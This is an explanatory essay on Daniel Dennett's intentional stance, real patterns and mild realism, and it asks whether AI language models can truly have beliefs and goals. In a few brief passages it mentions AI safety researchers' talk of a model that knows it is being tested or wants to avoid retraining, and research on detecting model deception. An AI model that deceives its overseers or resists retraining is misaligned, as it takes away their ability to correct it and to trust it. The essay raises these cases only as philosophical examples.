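# Real patterns and mild realism about the beliefs and goals of AI systems

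## Beliefs, stances and the question of what is real

Mild realism is a position in the philosophy of mind about what beliefs and desires are. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) held that a belief is an objective pattern in the behavior of a person, an animal or a machine, but that an observer can pick out the pattern only by treating the thing as a rational agent. His position lies between the view that beliefs are definite states inside the head and the view that talk of beliefs is a useful tool or a fiction.

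Dennett developed mild realism for people, animals and chess computers. It now matters to AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, because researchers there often say that a model *knows* it is being tested or *wants* to avoid retraining. If mild realism is right, such sentences can be true of a machine even if nobody ever finds a belief inside it. It is much harder to say whether they are true of present systems, and how precise that truth can be.

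Philosophers call beliefs, desires, hopes and intentions propositional attitudes, or attitudes for short. An attitude is a mental state directed at a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are different sentences that express the same proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Ahmed, who hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life. Someone else may doubt or fear the same proposition. People can also believe something without having it in mind, as nearly everyone believes that they have a head.

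People attribute attitudes to one another mainly to predict what others will do. Suppose Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at tonight's party. Anyone who knows this expects Jay to stay away. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* uses this example to show how effortlessly people reason this way.

People also attribute beliefs to software. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a programmer who decides that Gemini, Google's AI model, is confused because it "thinks" the project uses one Python tool when the project uses another. So the programmer mentions the right tool and tries again. Attributing the belief takes no effort, and it lets the programmer predict what will fix the problem.

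Usefulness only partly explains why people attribute beliefs and goals to AI systems. *AI and World Models* (2026) traces this to an instinct to infer mental states in anything that can hold a conversation, and treats the instinct as a serious problem for the use of AI. The *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) include a warning that people who see a mind in a chatbot may rely too heavily on it for advice and emotional support.

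How much mind people attribute to language models also depends on how the models are presented. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch nothing. Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far such models have each of 40 mental capacities. The average rating was 2.76 in the companion group and 2.40 among the other participants. "Knowing things" fell into a cluster of cognitive capacities that averaged 4.60, while "holding beliefs" and "having intentions" fell into a cluster with free will and self-awareness that averaged 1.75. Most philosophers think that knowing something involves believing it, so the participants were evidently not using "belief" in quite the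 philosophers' sense.

A five-minute video can change a viewer's inclination to see a mind in a model without changing the model. So neither the urge to see a mind in a machine nor a distaste for doing so is good evidence about whether one is there. Dennett proposed testing such attributions by deriving predictions from them and checking how accurate the predictions are.

### Three stances and a recipe

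In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) distinguished three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting what a thing will do. He returned to them in *True Believers* (1981) with more everyday examples.

Taking the *physical stance* means predicting what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. A cook does this in a simple way when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner too long. The physical stance always works in principle, but for anything complicated the calculation is usually too difficult to carry out.

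Someone taking the *design stance* ignores a system's physical details and predicts its behavior from what it was built, evolved or trained to do. Almost anyone can look at an alarm clock and say when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. This prediction assumes that the clock works as designed. If the clock were filled with liquid helium, predicting its behavior would require physics.

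Someone who takes the *intentional stance* toward a system treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett's main example is a chess computer. By 1971 the best ones were already too complex for their designers to predict by following the program. A human opponent could predict them better by asking which move would be most rational, given the rules, the position and the goal of checkmate. A typical position has a great many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen have any merit, so this method rules out most moves even when it doesn't identify a single one.

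Each step away from physics makes prediction easier but adds a way for it to fail. A design-stance prediction fails if something breaks. An intentional-stance prediction can fail even when nothing breaks, because the designers may have left a weakness in the program that makes the machine play a bad move. People can change stances, and those who take different stances towards the same machine do not contradict each other. In Dennett's example, the person playing against a chess computer takes the intentional stance towards it, the engineer who redesigns it takes the design stance, and the person who repairs it takes the physical stance.

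The recipe for the intentional stance runs as follows:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it *ought* to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

Dennett gives rules for working out what the system "ought" to believe and desire in steps 2 and 3. His working rule for beliefs is to attribute all the truths that are relevant to the system's interests and that its experience has made available. He does not normally know the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers in a room, although he could easily count, because he has no interest in it. False beliefs need a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, someone may believe a falsehood because they correctly believe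 that Jones said it, that Jones is clever and that Jones did not wish to deceive them. For desires, the interpreter starts with a basic list (survival, food, comfort, the absence of pain) and adds whatever the system believes is a means to those ends. The interpreter first assumes that the system is perfectly rational, then lowers that estimate as the system makes mistakes.

Suppose a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. Following the recipe, we say the mouse believes the cat and the cheese are where it sees them, and that it wants to eat the cheese and avoid the cat. Anyone can then predict that it will go to the cheese, without having studied mice in mazes.

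Dennett acknowledged that interpreting behaviour is circular, because what an action reveals about a creature's beliefs depends on what the creature wants, and what it reveals about the creature's wants depends on what the creature believes. He thought that three things constrain the interpretation: the creature's evident needs, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well. That assumption does not apply to a system that did not evolve, and such a system may not have evident needs either.

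### What makes something a believer

In 1971 Dennett wrote that by calling the chess computer an intentional system, he meant only that one can explain and predict its moves by ascribing beliefs to it, not that it *really* has them. The predictions would be the same whether people called the ascribed states "beliefs" or "Intentional whatnots".

Ten years later, Dennett had dropped this caution and argued that any system the strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". A *true believer* is a system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. To believe a particular proposition is to be a true believer whose best (most predictive) interpretation includes that proposition.

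An obvious worry is that everything will count as having beliefs and desires. Dennett raised it himself, using the lectern he was speaking from as an example. Suppose the lectern believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would then predict that it will stay put, and it does. But everyone knew that already, and the interpreter picked the beliefs and desires to fit. The intentional stance adds no predictive power here, so there is no reason to adopt it towards the lectern.

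Thermostats are a more awkward case, because the strategy does work on them a little. Dennett put them at the very bottom of the scale, with about half a dozen beliefs. Even then, little ties a thermostat's states to heat in particular, since the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment. Suppose the thermostat also had an eye that could spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs without internal changes, and it would make more sense to say that its beliefs are about a particular room and its temperature. Dennett saw no "magic moment" at which real belief begins, so the question of whether a language model has beliefs may have an answer that comes in degrees.

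The other worry is that whether someone has beliefs now depends on the observer. If Martians could predict every human movement from physics alone, people might not count as believers to them. Dennett replied that an observer can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but that its success or failure is an objective matter. The Martians could predict the exact motion of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But they would miss something real if they did not also see that countless other finger movements, by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Dennett called what they would miss a *real pattern*, a term he later tied to whether data can be described in fewer bits than a full list would take.

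### Five positions on a line

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, placed himself among four other philosophers. All five, as he told it, accept that everyday talk of beliefs and desires predicts behaviour well, and they disagree about what explains this. From the most realist to the least:

- **Jerry Fodor** held that beliefs are definite inner states, formulas in a "language of thought" in the brain; this is full realism, which Dennett called "industrial-strength".
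- **Donald Davidson** held that attitudes are real and show up in behaviour under interpretation, and that two equally good interpretations differ only as Fahrenheit differs from Celsius.
- **Dennett** held that attitudes are real patterns in behaviour, visible only from the intentional stance, and that two equally good interpretations may disagree in earnest.
- **Richard Rorty** held, on Dennett's reading, that the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders.
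- **Paul Churchland** held that there are no beliefs, and expected neuroscience to replace talk of them with something better.

Davidson and Dennett both defend versions of interpretationism, the view that having an attitude consists in being well interpreted as having it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies this view to language agents, programs that combine a language model with capacities such as memory and planning. One such agent spends its day in a long series of conversations, and a party gradually takes shape. Unless we attribute to the agent the goal of holding a party, little connects the conversations.

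Two more labels are common in discussions of Dennett and are often confused. *Instrumentalism* is the view that attributing attitudes is a tool for prediction and does not state facts about the system. *Fictionalism* is the view that attitude talk is literally false or make-believe, though worth keeping. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the difference is that instrumentalists compare belief talk to a successful scientific instrument or model, while fictionalists compare it to storytelling.

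Toon, in *Fictionalism and the folk*, finds a sharper difference between fictionalism and instrumentalism in what the words mean. Toon's fictionalist agrees with Fodor that "John believes that planes can fly", read literally, reports a state inside John's head. But on the fictionalist's view the speaker is only pretending to assert that, much as someone who says the town of Crotone is "on the arch of the Italian boot" is not claiming that there is a giant boot in the Mediterranean. The pretence still conveys something true about the coastline, or about John. An instrumentalist needs no pretence, because on that view the sentence doesn't report a state inside John's head, even when read literally.

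Dennett accepted neither label in the end. He had once called his own view "instrumentalism", but Stich reports in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism* that Dennett came to think the choice "a tactical error". The word is also looser than the definition above suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still counts him as a "soft" instrumentalist, meaning someone who grants that beliefs are real, but only in the way the equator is.

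### What a language model is

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. Other software picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

*Training* sets the huge collection of stored numbers that the calculation depends on. At first, the model predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to make the correct continuation more probable. In later rounds, the procedure reinforces answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly.

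The *prompt* is the text that a user or developer supplies, such as a question or a set of instructions. The *context* is everything the model processes at a given moment: the prompt, the conversation so far, any documents, and the part of the answer already produced. *Activations* are the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes a context. They change from word to word, and researchers with access to the model can record them, which is the nearest thing to scanning a brain.

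Many models also produce *written reasoning*, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read this reasoning, but the model generates it the same way it generates any other text, and it may not match the calculation that determines the answer. An AI agent is a model that developers have connected to tools, so that its output can run code or send an email.

Developers train most models to answer by default as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, a character called the *assistant persona*. Smith and colleagues note that models also readily play other characters, and may treat even a description of a situation as an instruction to do so.

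Someone who wants to predict a model's behavior can take any of the three stances. The physical stance would mean following electrical signals through computer chips, which is hopeless in practice. The design stance works better. For example, a model whose training rewarded answers that people liked will probably flatter them. The programmer with the confused coding assistant successfully used the intentional stance.

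This method is not always so easy to apply, because it requires some idea of what the system ought to want. Smith and colleagues observe that for animals, feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses in most situations, and an observer can work back from the action to the belief. There is no agreed list of goals for language models. "Reduce the training error" is a candidate, but Smith and colleagues compare it to saying that every animal aims to maximise its genetic fitness, which animals do not think about. A chatbot's beliefs also seem to shift with its context. It does little except produce text, so when it contradicts itself, an observer has no separate action to show which statement it believes.

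Three questions therefore test mild realism: whether a model can lie, which requires believing that what it says is false; whether it can know something it does not say; and whether it has one set of goals rather than another.

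## What makes a pattern real

If beliefs are patterns in behaviour, then anyone who attributes a belief to a model can be wrong because the pattern isn't there. Mild realism therefore needs a way to tell real patterns from imagined ones. Dennett developed his in *Real Patterns* using pictures made of black and white dots, which are much simpler than minds.

### Six frames of dots

A computer program printed the six pictures, which Dennett called frames and labelled A to F. Each has ten rows of ninety dots. In each row the program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, which makes five black bars. Dennett called this pattern *bar code*. The program also added noise by giving some dots the wrong colour: 1 per cent of them in frame D, 10 per cent in B, 25 per cent in A and C, 33 per cent in E and 50 per cent in F.

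The bars stand out in D, and a viewer can still make them out through the heavier noise. Nobody can see them in F, because half the dots have the wrong colour, so knowing that a dot lies in a bar gives no clue to its colour. The same program made all six frames, but Dennett thought there was no bar code pattern in F. He held that a pattern, in the basic sense of the word, is something an observer could recognise, so he took the apparent contradiction in "indiscernible pattern" seriously.

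To make this precise, Dennett considered how many bits it takes to send a frame to someone who can't see it. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The sender can go through the dots one at a time ("black, white, white..."), which takes 900 bits. He called this the *bit map*. It works for every frame, with or without a pattern, but some frames can be sent with a shorter message.

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had used the same idea to define randomness. A series is random if the shortest program that can specify it to a computer has about as many bits as the series itself. Dennett concludes that a pattern exists in some data, and is real, if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

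Dennett explained in a footnote why a sender can't fairly shorten the message by naming the frames in advance and then transmitting only the letter F. A fair scheme has to cover every possible frame. There are 2^900 possible frames, so numbering them all takes up to 900 bits per frame.

### Counting the bits

Dennett gave no figures for his frames, so the calculation here is not his. His sample description of frame D states the bar code and then lists the exceptions by position: dot 57, dot 88 and so on. Picking out one of 900 positions takes log₂ 900 bits, or about 9.8. Frame D has nine wrong dots, so its list takes about 88 bits, far fewer than the 900 needed to record every dot separately. The list gets longer with every wrong dot, and at 25 per cent noise there are 225 of them, which would take about 2,200 bits.

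There is a better method. The sender can go through the frame marking each dot "as expected" or "exception", and then compress that series of marks. When exceptions are rare, the marks contain long runs of "as expected", and a good code gives such runs very short names. Information theory sets the limit. If a fraction *q* of the dots are wrong, at random, the best possible code needs on average H(q) bits per dot, where

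H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q).

| Noise | Frames | Wrong dots | Bits to list them by position | Bits with an ideal code | Bit map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | D | 9 | 88 | 73 | 900 |
| 10% | B | 90 | 883 | 422 | 900 |
| 25% | A, C | 225 | 2,208 | 730 | 900 |
| 33% | E | 297 | 2,915 | 823 | 900 |
| 50% | F | 450 | 4,416 | 900 | 900 |

Listing the positions of the wrong dots is shorter than the bit map only up to about 92 wrong dots, or roughly 10 per cent noise. Judged by that method alone, frames A, C and E have no pattern, although anyone can see the bars in them. An ideal code describes each of the three in fewer than the bit map's 900 bits. A pattern can therefore be real even when one sensible way of describing the data is no shorter than the bit map, which is why Dennett's rule requires only that *some* description be shorter. He also wrote that describing F in terms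 of bars and exceptions would take only trivially more space than the bit map. That is true of the ideal code, but a plain list of positions would be nearly five times as long as the bit map.

The table leaves out the bits needed to describe the bars themselves, which matter for frame E. The ideal code saves 77 bits there, less than ten characters of ordinary text, so bar code counts as real in E only if the chosen language can describe the bars in fewer bits than that. In a frame a hundred times larger, the saving would be about 7,700 bits, which would easily cover the description. Dennett did think of each frame as a window on a much larger body of data.

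Noise weakens a pattern gradually. The website Geometry Matters shows the philosopher Tyler Millhouse's version of the test, which uses a checkerboard instead of the bars. Six 65 KB images with increasing amounts of noise compress to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB.

No general method can find the shortest description, because the length of the shortest program for a series is not computable (Gładziejewski 2025, *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*). Finding a short description shows that there is a pattern, but a pattern may still exist if the search fails.

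The noise in frame F came from a computer's random number generator. Dennett mentions in another footnote that such generators are short routines, which anyone with a copy can use to produce exactly the same digits. A description made up of the routine, its starting value and the bar code might well take fewer than 900 bits. If so, F is not random by Chaitin's definition, and it has a real pattern after all, though nobody could see it.

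In practice, people compare the descriptions they have. Under the *minimum description length* principle, they choose the one that takes the fewest bits in total, counting both those that state the model and those that correct its errors. Gładziejewski applies the principle to the series 0110111001101110. Repeating 01 eight times takes 2 bits to state and gets ten digits wrong, so at one bit per error the total is 12. Repeating 01101111 twice takes 8 bits to state and gets two digits wrong, for a total of 10. Copying out the series takes 16 bits, so the repeated 01101111 is the best of the three descriptions.

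But the candidates don't include "01101110 twice", which would describe the series exactly in 8 bits. The principle can only rank descriptions of a series, or interpretations of a person, that somebody has thought of. One bit per error is also too few, because specifying where an error falls among 16 digits takes 4 bits. At that rate, Gładziejewski's winning description takes 16 bits, as many as copying out the series.

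### Patterns that some observers miss

A pattern can exist even if a particular observer can't pick it out. Dennett imagined writing frame B in hexadecimal, a notation that replaces each group of four dots with one of sixteen symbols. The bars are ten dots wide, so the symbols don't line up with them, and he thought a reader could hardly tell the result from a random series. He overstated this a little, because about half the symbols would still be F or 0, compared with one in eight in a random series, but nobody would see bars in them.

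What people know also affects which patterns they can see. Expert chess players can accurately recall a position from a real game after a glance, but they do much worse when the same pieces are in random positions. Novices find both boards equally hard. Dennett's intentional stance works like the expert's knowledge of chess, because it lets people see existing order in behaviour that they would otherwise miss.

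Observers also want different amounts of detail for different purposes. They may describe frame A as bar code with 225 listed exceptions, as bar code with 25 per cent noise, or as just bar code. Attributing a desire is usually like calling the frame "just bar code". Someone who says that Jay wants to avoid Sally expects to be wrong about Jay occasionally and doesn't list the exceptions. Two observers who tolerate different errors may settle on different patterns in the same data, and Dennett's argument about rival interpretations starts from that possibility.

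### The Game of Life

Behaviour unfolds over time, and the frames do not. Dennett's next example was the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised and which has no players. It consists of a grid of square cells, each either ON or OFF, and a clock. At each tick, every cell counts how many of its eight neighbours are ON:

- if exactly two are ON, the cell stays as it is;
- if exactly three are ON, the cell is ON at the next tick;
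- otherwise the cell is OFF at the next tick.

In a horizontal row of three ON cells, the middle cell has two ON neighbours, so it stays ON. Each end cell has only one, so it goes OFF. The cells just above and below the middle each have three, so they come ON. The row becomes a column, and at the next tick it becomes a row again.

The rule is the whole physics of this world, and the state of every cell is visible. Anyone can predict from the physical stance without error by applying the rule one tick at a time.

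Some arrangements of cells seem to move. A *glider* is a group of five ON cells that changes shape and, after four ticks, returns to its original form one cell further along a diagonal. We naturally say that the glider has moved, even though cells can't move. After eight ticks, it occupies none of the cells it started in. Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, says that such objects "persist only structurally". Other patterns, called *eaters*, can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair themselves.

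Someone who thinks in terms of gliders and eaters can predict what a large arrangement will do without calculating each cell, and can even design machines out of these parts. These predictions are usually right but can fail, because stray debris can break a glider, and an observer who isn't following individual cells won't anticipate it.

Gliders and eaters can in principle form a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. William Poundstone, who wrote a book about the game, calculated that a self-reproducing version would need about ten trillion cells. On a screen with cells one millimetre wide, it would be about three kilometres across, and a viewer far enough away to see all of it would see only a hazy glow.

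Suppose such a machine runs a chess program and plays against itself. Predicting its next move cell by cell means following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, which takes on the order of a billion billion steps. An observer who realises that the machine is a computer can do far less work by tracking its symbols and machine states. But the observer has to know which streams of gliders stand for which symbols, and the prediction may still fail if debris wrecks the machine. An observer who realises that it is playing chess can simply look for White's best move, perhaps without pencil and paper, but this prediction will also fail whenever the program plays badly.

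Dennett called the scale of this compression "stupendous", but his test measures bits, and the observer mostly saves work. The starting position and Conway's three-line rule are an extremely short description that already determines everything that happens on the grid. Talk of gliders may help to shorten the description of the starting position, but after that, neither gliders nor chess moves are needed for an exact description. They are useful because no observer could actually carry out the billion billion steps. The Game of Life thus supports a somewhat different test from the one Dennett stated for the frames, under which a pattern is real if using it yields good predictions for much less effort.

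### Is the test too cheap?

The bit-counting rule is strict in the sense that almost all possible data have no pattern worth mentioning. There are far fewer short descriptions than possible frames, so fewer than one in 500,000 of all possible 900-dot frames has a description that saves at least 20 bits.

Dennett's 1991 rule accepts too many descriptions when the data do have a pattern. Take his example of a lectern and its supposed desire to stay put, and suppose someone records the lectern's position every second for an hour. The full record has 3,600 identical entries, and "it wants to stay where it is, and acts accordingly" is much shorter, so by the letter of the rule the lectern's desire is a real pattern. Dennett had earlier rejected the desire because it adds no predictive power. That is a good reason, but it depends on comparing the desire with a rival description, "it stays put",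 whereas the 1991 rule compares it only with the full record, or bit map.

Dennett faced a related worry about abstract objects. He had long compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Peter Smith objected that centres of gravity are useful fictions, while Fred Dretske objected that they are real. In response, Dennett invented his *lost-sock centre*, the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost. As an abstract object, it is as well defined as any centre of gravity and has the same standing. Dennett declined to say whether abstract objects in general exist, but he thought centres of gravity deserve to be called real because they are *good* abstract objects, ones that help to represent real forces.

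In *Back from the Drawing Board*, a reply to his critics, Dennett (1993) gave the example of a sailboat, whose low centre of gravity helps keep it from capsizing. Nothing comparable depends on the lost-sock centre. Its location might help a little in predicting where he will lose his next sock, but his home address would work at least as well.

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that there is no principled way to exclude such cases, and that if any pattern is real, all of them are. The argument starts from the arithmetical fact that any data set is the sum of any chosen pattern and a remainder. Scientists constantly use this freedom to pick out different patterns in the same data. In measurements of sea height around the globe, oceanographers find a bulge of about 20 kilometres at the equator, which they attribute to the Earth's rotation. They also find a difference of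 some 150 metres between Iceland and Sri Lanka, which they attribute to uneven gravity, and one of 0.2 metres between the two ends of the Panama Canal, which is due to local causes such as tides and currents. Researchers studying the bulge treat the effects of tides as noise, while others study those effects as their main subject.

McAllister then argues directly against the compression criterion. Suppose a cause produces pattern P in some data, and P gives the shortest description of the data. If the other causes change, a bogus pattern Q may give the shortest description instead, even though the cause of P operates just as before. Dennett's frames already contain something like this, since the step that prints the bars runs for F exactly as it does for D.

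This is right as a warning about inferring causes. But Dennett asked which regularities an observer could exploit, and nobody can exploit the bars in F. Q also isn't clearly bogus in the new data. In McAllister's example, someone chooses the other causes so that Q stands out, so Q is there because of those choices.

McAllister also objects that using prediction as a test makes a pattern's reality depend on an arbitrary level of noise. But Dennett's standard was doing better than chance, and for black and white dots chance is fixed at 50 per cent. McAllister does show that rich data contain a great many patterns at once, and that counting bits won't narrow them down to a few.

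### Haugeland on recognising a pattern

The philosopher John Haugeland thought Dennett had not settled what a pattern is. In "Pattern and Being", which appeared in the same volume as Dennett's 1993 reply, he accused Dennett of wavering between the reality of a pattern and the reality of its elements. Dennett admitted this and explained that he had meant features of a pattern, such as a bar, and had never doubted that the dots were real. He also conceded that calling his view "mild realism" had been at least a tactical mistake.

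Haugeland's more serious charge was that Dennett defined a pattern in two ways, sometimes as something observers can recognise and sometimes as whatever makes data compressible, regardless of observers. Dennett replied that the two definitions coincide, because any series that isn't random has a pattern that some possible observer could recognise, even if that observer had to be the whole universe. This saves the definition by making recognition very undemanding. Dennett accepted that, since by recognition he meant only telling things apart and reacting to them differently.

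They also disagreed about parts and wholes. Haugeland argued that if recognisable patterns had to be arrangements of prior elements, people would have to recognise the elements first. Dennett's counterexample was the word "boat" seen dimly or from far away. A reader often recognises the word from its context before making out the *b*.

For Haugeland, recognising something requires more than reacting to it, because it must be possible to get it wrong. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, an essay on his work, gives the example of a cow that looks like a deer from a distance. Seeing "a deer" and then, closer up, "a cow" is a contradiction only for someone who holds that deer don't turn into cows, and then the close-up sightings outweigh the distant one. Haugeland called such rules *constitutive standards*. In chess they are the rules of the game. For beliefs and desires the standard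 is rationality, so an interpreter who meets apparent irrationality must first try to explain it and, if that fails, stop attributing the attitudes.

An online reading group on Haugeland's essay (Streetlight, *Reading for Feburary*, 2016) came up with a case that this excludes. Someone plans a whole chess game in his head and then declares that each ring of his phone is the next move. The phone isn't playing chess, because the game would go the same way whatever the phone did. With the chess player in the Game of Life, by contrast, once an observer has decided which glider streams stand for which moves, the next stream can prove the observer's prediction wrong.

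The lectern fails for a similar reason. If someone pushes it across the room, it doesn't resist or come back. An interpreter who then says it has changed its mind is treating it like the phone.

On Haugeland's view, however, nobody could have irrational beliefs. If rationality defines belief as the rules define chess, an irrational belief is not a belief, just as a move along a row is not a bishop's move. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* objects that nearly everyone's beliefs contain inconsistencies. This objection counts against a standard that believers must always meet. A standard that they must mostly meet would still exclude the lectern and the phone, and it is close to Dennett's practice of assuming perfect rationality and then lowering the estimate.

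### Stricter tests

James Ladyman and Don Ross revised Dennett's rule in their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*. Their definition, which McAllister quotes in full, adds two main requirements. A pattern must be *projectible*, meaning that it supports predictions about cases outside the data. It must also be indispensable, meaning that no simpler real pattern would yield the same predictions. They measure simplicity by *logical depth*, roughly the amount of computing needed to reconstruct the data from a short description.

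Projectibility excludes coincidences. If twenty tosses of a fair coin happen to alternate between heads and tails, "heads, tails, ten times over" describes them briefly but doesn't help predict the next toss. Indispensability excludes the lectern's desire, since "it stays put" predicts just as much with less effort. It probably also excludes the thermostat's few beliefs, since "it switches the heating on below 20 degrees" predicts everything they would. A good chess computer's beliefs and goals pass this test, because the obvious alternative, working through its program, takes far more computing.

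McAllister objects that this definition allows at most one real pattern in any set of data. That would conflict with Dennett's view, which was meant to allow two equally real patterns in one person's behaviour. But McAllister's reading seems too strong. The definition would exclude one of two patterns only if the simpler one also predicted what the other predicts. The bulge at the equator is simpler than the tides but doesn't predict them, so it gives no reason to exclude them.

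A simpler definition than logical depth drops computing effort and counts only information. Under this definition, a pattern is real if ignoring it would leave something in the data undescribed. In frame D, "the first ten columns are mostly black" would not be a real pattern, because anyone who has the bar code already knows it. This definition is risky for a mild realist. In the Game of Life, the starting position and the rule together describe everything, so if they count among the available patterns, the chess player's goals are redundant and therefore not real. Beliefs and desires could be ruled out in the same way in any system that runs on exact lower-level laws. A defender of mild realism therefore has good reason to keep effort in the definition, even though effort depends partly on the kind of observer.

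The philosopher of physics David Wallace proposes a test he calls Dennett's Criterion, quoted in Mulder (2024): whether a pattern is real depends on how useful the theories that include it are for explanation and prediction. The lost-sock centre clearly fails this test. Wallace developed the criterion for physics, where the same stuff can be particles at one scale and a continuous fluid at another, and Wallace (2024) concedes that real patterns are only part of the answer there.

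Ladyman has since argued that the Game of Life is misleading in another way. A glider shows up in only one kind of data, the states of the cells. Things that scientists accept as real usually show up in several kinds. Many physicists and chemists had believed in atoms for decades, but the mathematician Henri Poincaré accepted them only when entirely different methods of counting them gave matching results. Ladyman calls this *triangulation*.

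Applied to attitudes, triangulation would give more support to a belief that shows in what people do, bet on and find surprising than to one that shows only in what they say. Researchers can get a second kind of evidence about a chatbot only by giving it tools and watching what it does with them, or by recording its activations.

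## How mild realism differs from its rivals

Someone can agree that human behaviour contains real patterns and still deny that those patterns are beliefs. Fodor thinks the beliefs lie behind the pattern, in the head. A fictionalist thinks that talk of beliefs is a colourful way of describing it. To compare these positions, it helps to split mild realism into three claims that Dennett combined:

1. Adopting the intentional stance towards something is optional.
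2. How well the stance would work, if someone adopted it, is an objective fact about the thing.
3. Believing that *p* consists in being a system whose most predictive interpretation includes the belief that *p*.

Dennett's claim that the stance is optional has caused him the most trouble, because by itself it suggests that people may see beliefs wherever they like. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, advised him to drop the word "stance" for this reason. Bennett also distinguished two questions that critics had treated as one, whether sentences like "she believes that it is raining" can be solidly true and whether there are such items as beliefs. For example, it can be true that someone has lost her voice without any object having gone missing. Mild realism requires only that the sentences be true, while Fodor's view also requires that the items exist.

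### The Martians

The philosopher Robert Nozick came up with the Martians who can predict people from physics alone. We are to them what thermostats are to clever engineers. They see Wall Street as a mass of particles, and they can calculate days ahead which ink marks will record the closing Dow Jones average. If people are not believers from the Martians' point of view, then being a believer seems to depend on being observed by someone who is bad at physics.

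One answer to this is Dennett's example of a stockbroker who could have placed the same order with countless other finger movements. Dennett compared the order to a spark plug, because nobody understands an engine without realising that various devices would work in the same socket.

He also imagined a prediction contest in which a Martian and an Earthling watch Mrs Gardner answer her telephone. She greets her husband, repeats that he will be home within the hour with his boss, asks him to pick up a bottle of wine and tells him to drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating an extraordinary number of interactions, including the braking that prevents a collision at a junction five miles away. The Earthling knows nothing about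 the junction. To a Martian who lacked the idea of belief, the Earthling's success would look like magic.

Dennett admitted that the story has a flaw, because a Martian who competes against an Earthling already treats the Earthling as something that has beliefs and wants to win. A member of his Oxford audience also objected that the Martian could use physics to predict the Earthling's prediction, so it would not surprise him. Dennett agreed but thought the Martian would still be baffled, because his calculations would show a lump of matter producing a true sentence about the car after receiving almost no information about it.

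The contest shows that the stance's success doesn't just reflect human ignorance. Even an observer who can calculate everything has to explain how so little information yields such a good prediction, and the explanation lies in the Gardner household. But the story doesn't establish Dennett's further claim that the patterns are describable *only* from the intentional stance. A Martian who can calculate what the broker's fingers did can also calculate what would have happened if the broker had used his other hand, or if a colleague had made the call. With enough of these calculations, the Martian could find the whole class of movements that have the same effect on the market and give it a name of his own. A mild realist can accept this, since the Martian would have found the same pattern by a slower method.

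A Martian could also accept that people are predictable in this way but ask, as Dennett's rivals do, why being predictable should count as having beliefs.

### Why attributing beliefs works

As Dennett describes it, Fodor explains the success of predicting behaviour from beliefs and goals by a hidden process in the head, where the pattern exists in pure form. Slips, observers' mistakes and other noise then partly obscure it. On this view, anyone who could read the language of thought directly in the brain would see the same pattern as in behaviour, only sharper. Dennett produced his six frames of dots in a similar way, with a program that printed perfect bars and then added noise.

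So he made another set of frames by the reverse process. He scattered black dots most densely around five positions across the frame and thinned them out gradually in between. Then he repeatedly placed a narrow vertical window, three dots high, at random on the frame and gave all the dots in it the colour of the majority. Bars with hard edges gradually appeared, although no step in the process printed a bar. A careful observer can tell the two sets apart because the edges in the second set are more often slightly out of place, but "bar code" may still be the best short description of both.

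Dennett and Churchland had similar views of how language sharpens belief. Brain processes are complicated and graded, but words are discrete, so people's reports of their thoughts are more clear-cut than the thoughts themselves. In Dennett's comic example, a customer orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many he wants. If the customer has to name a number, he ends up with a more exact desire than he came in with.

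None of this refutes Fodor, and in 1981 Dennett even expected some version of the language of thought to prove correct. He complained that people confuse the empirical claim that there is a real pattern in behaviour with the further empirical claim that a roughly matching pattern in the brain produces it. He considered the evidence overwhelming for the first claim and suggestive for the second. If neuroscientists searched thoroughly and found no matching pattern in the brain, Fodor would have to conclude that there are no beliefs, but Dennett would not.

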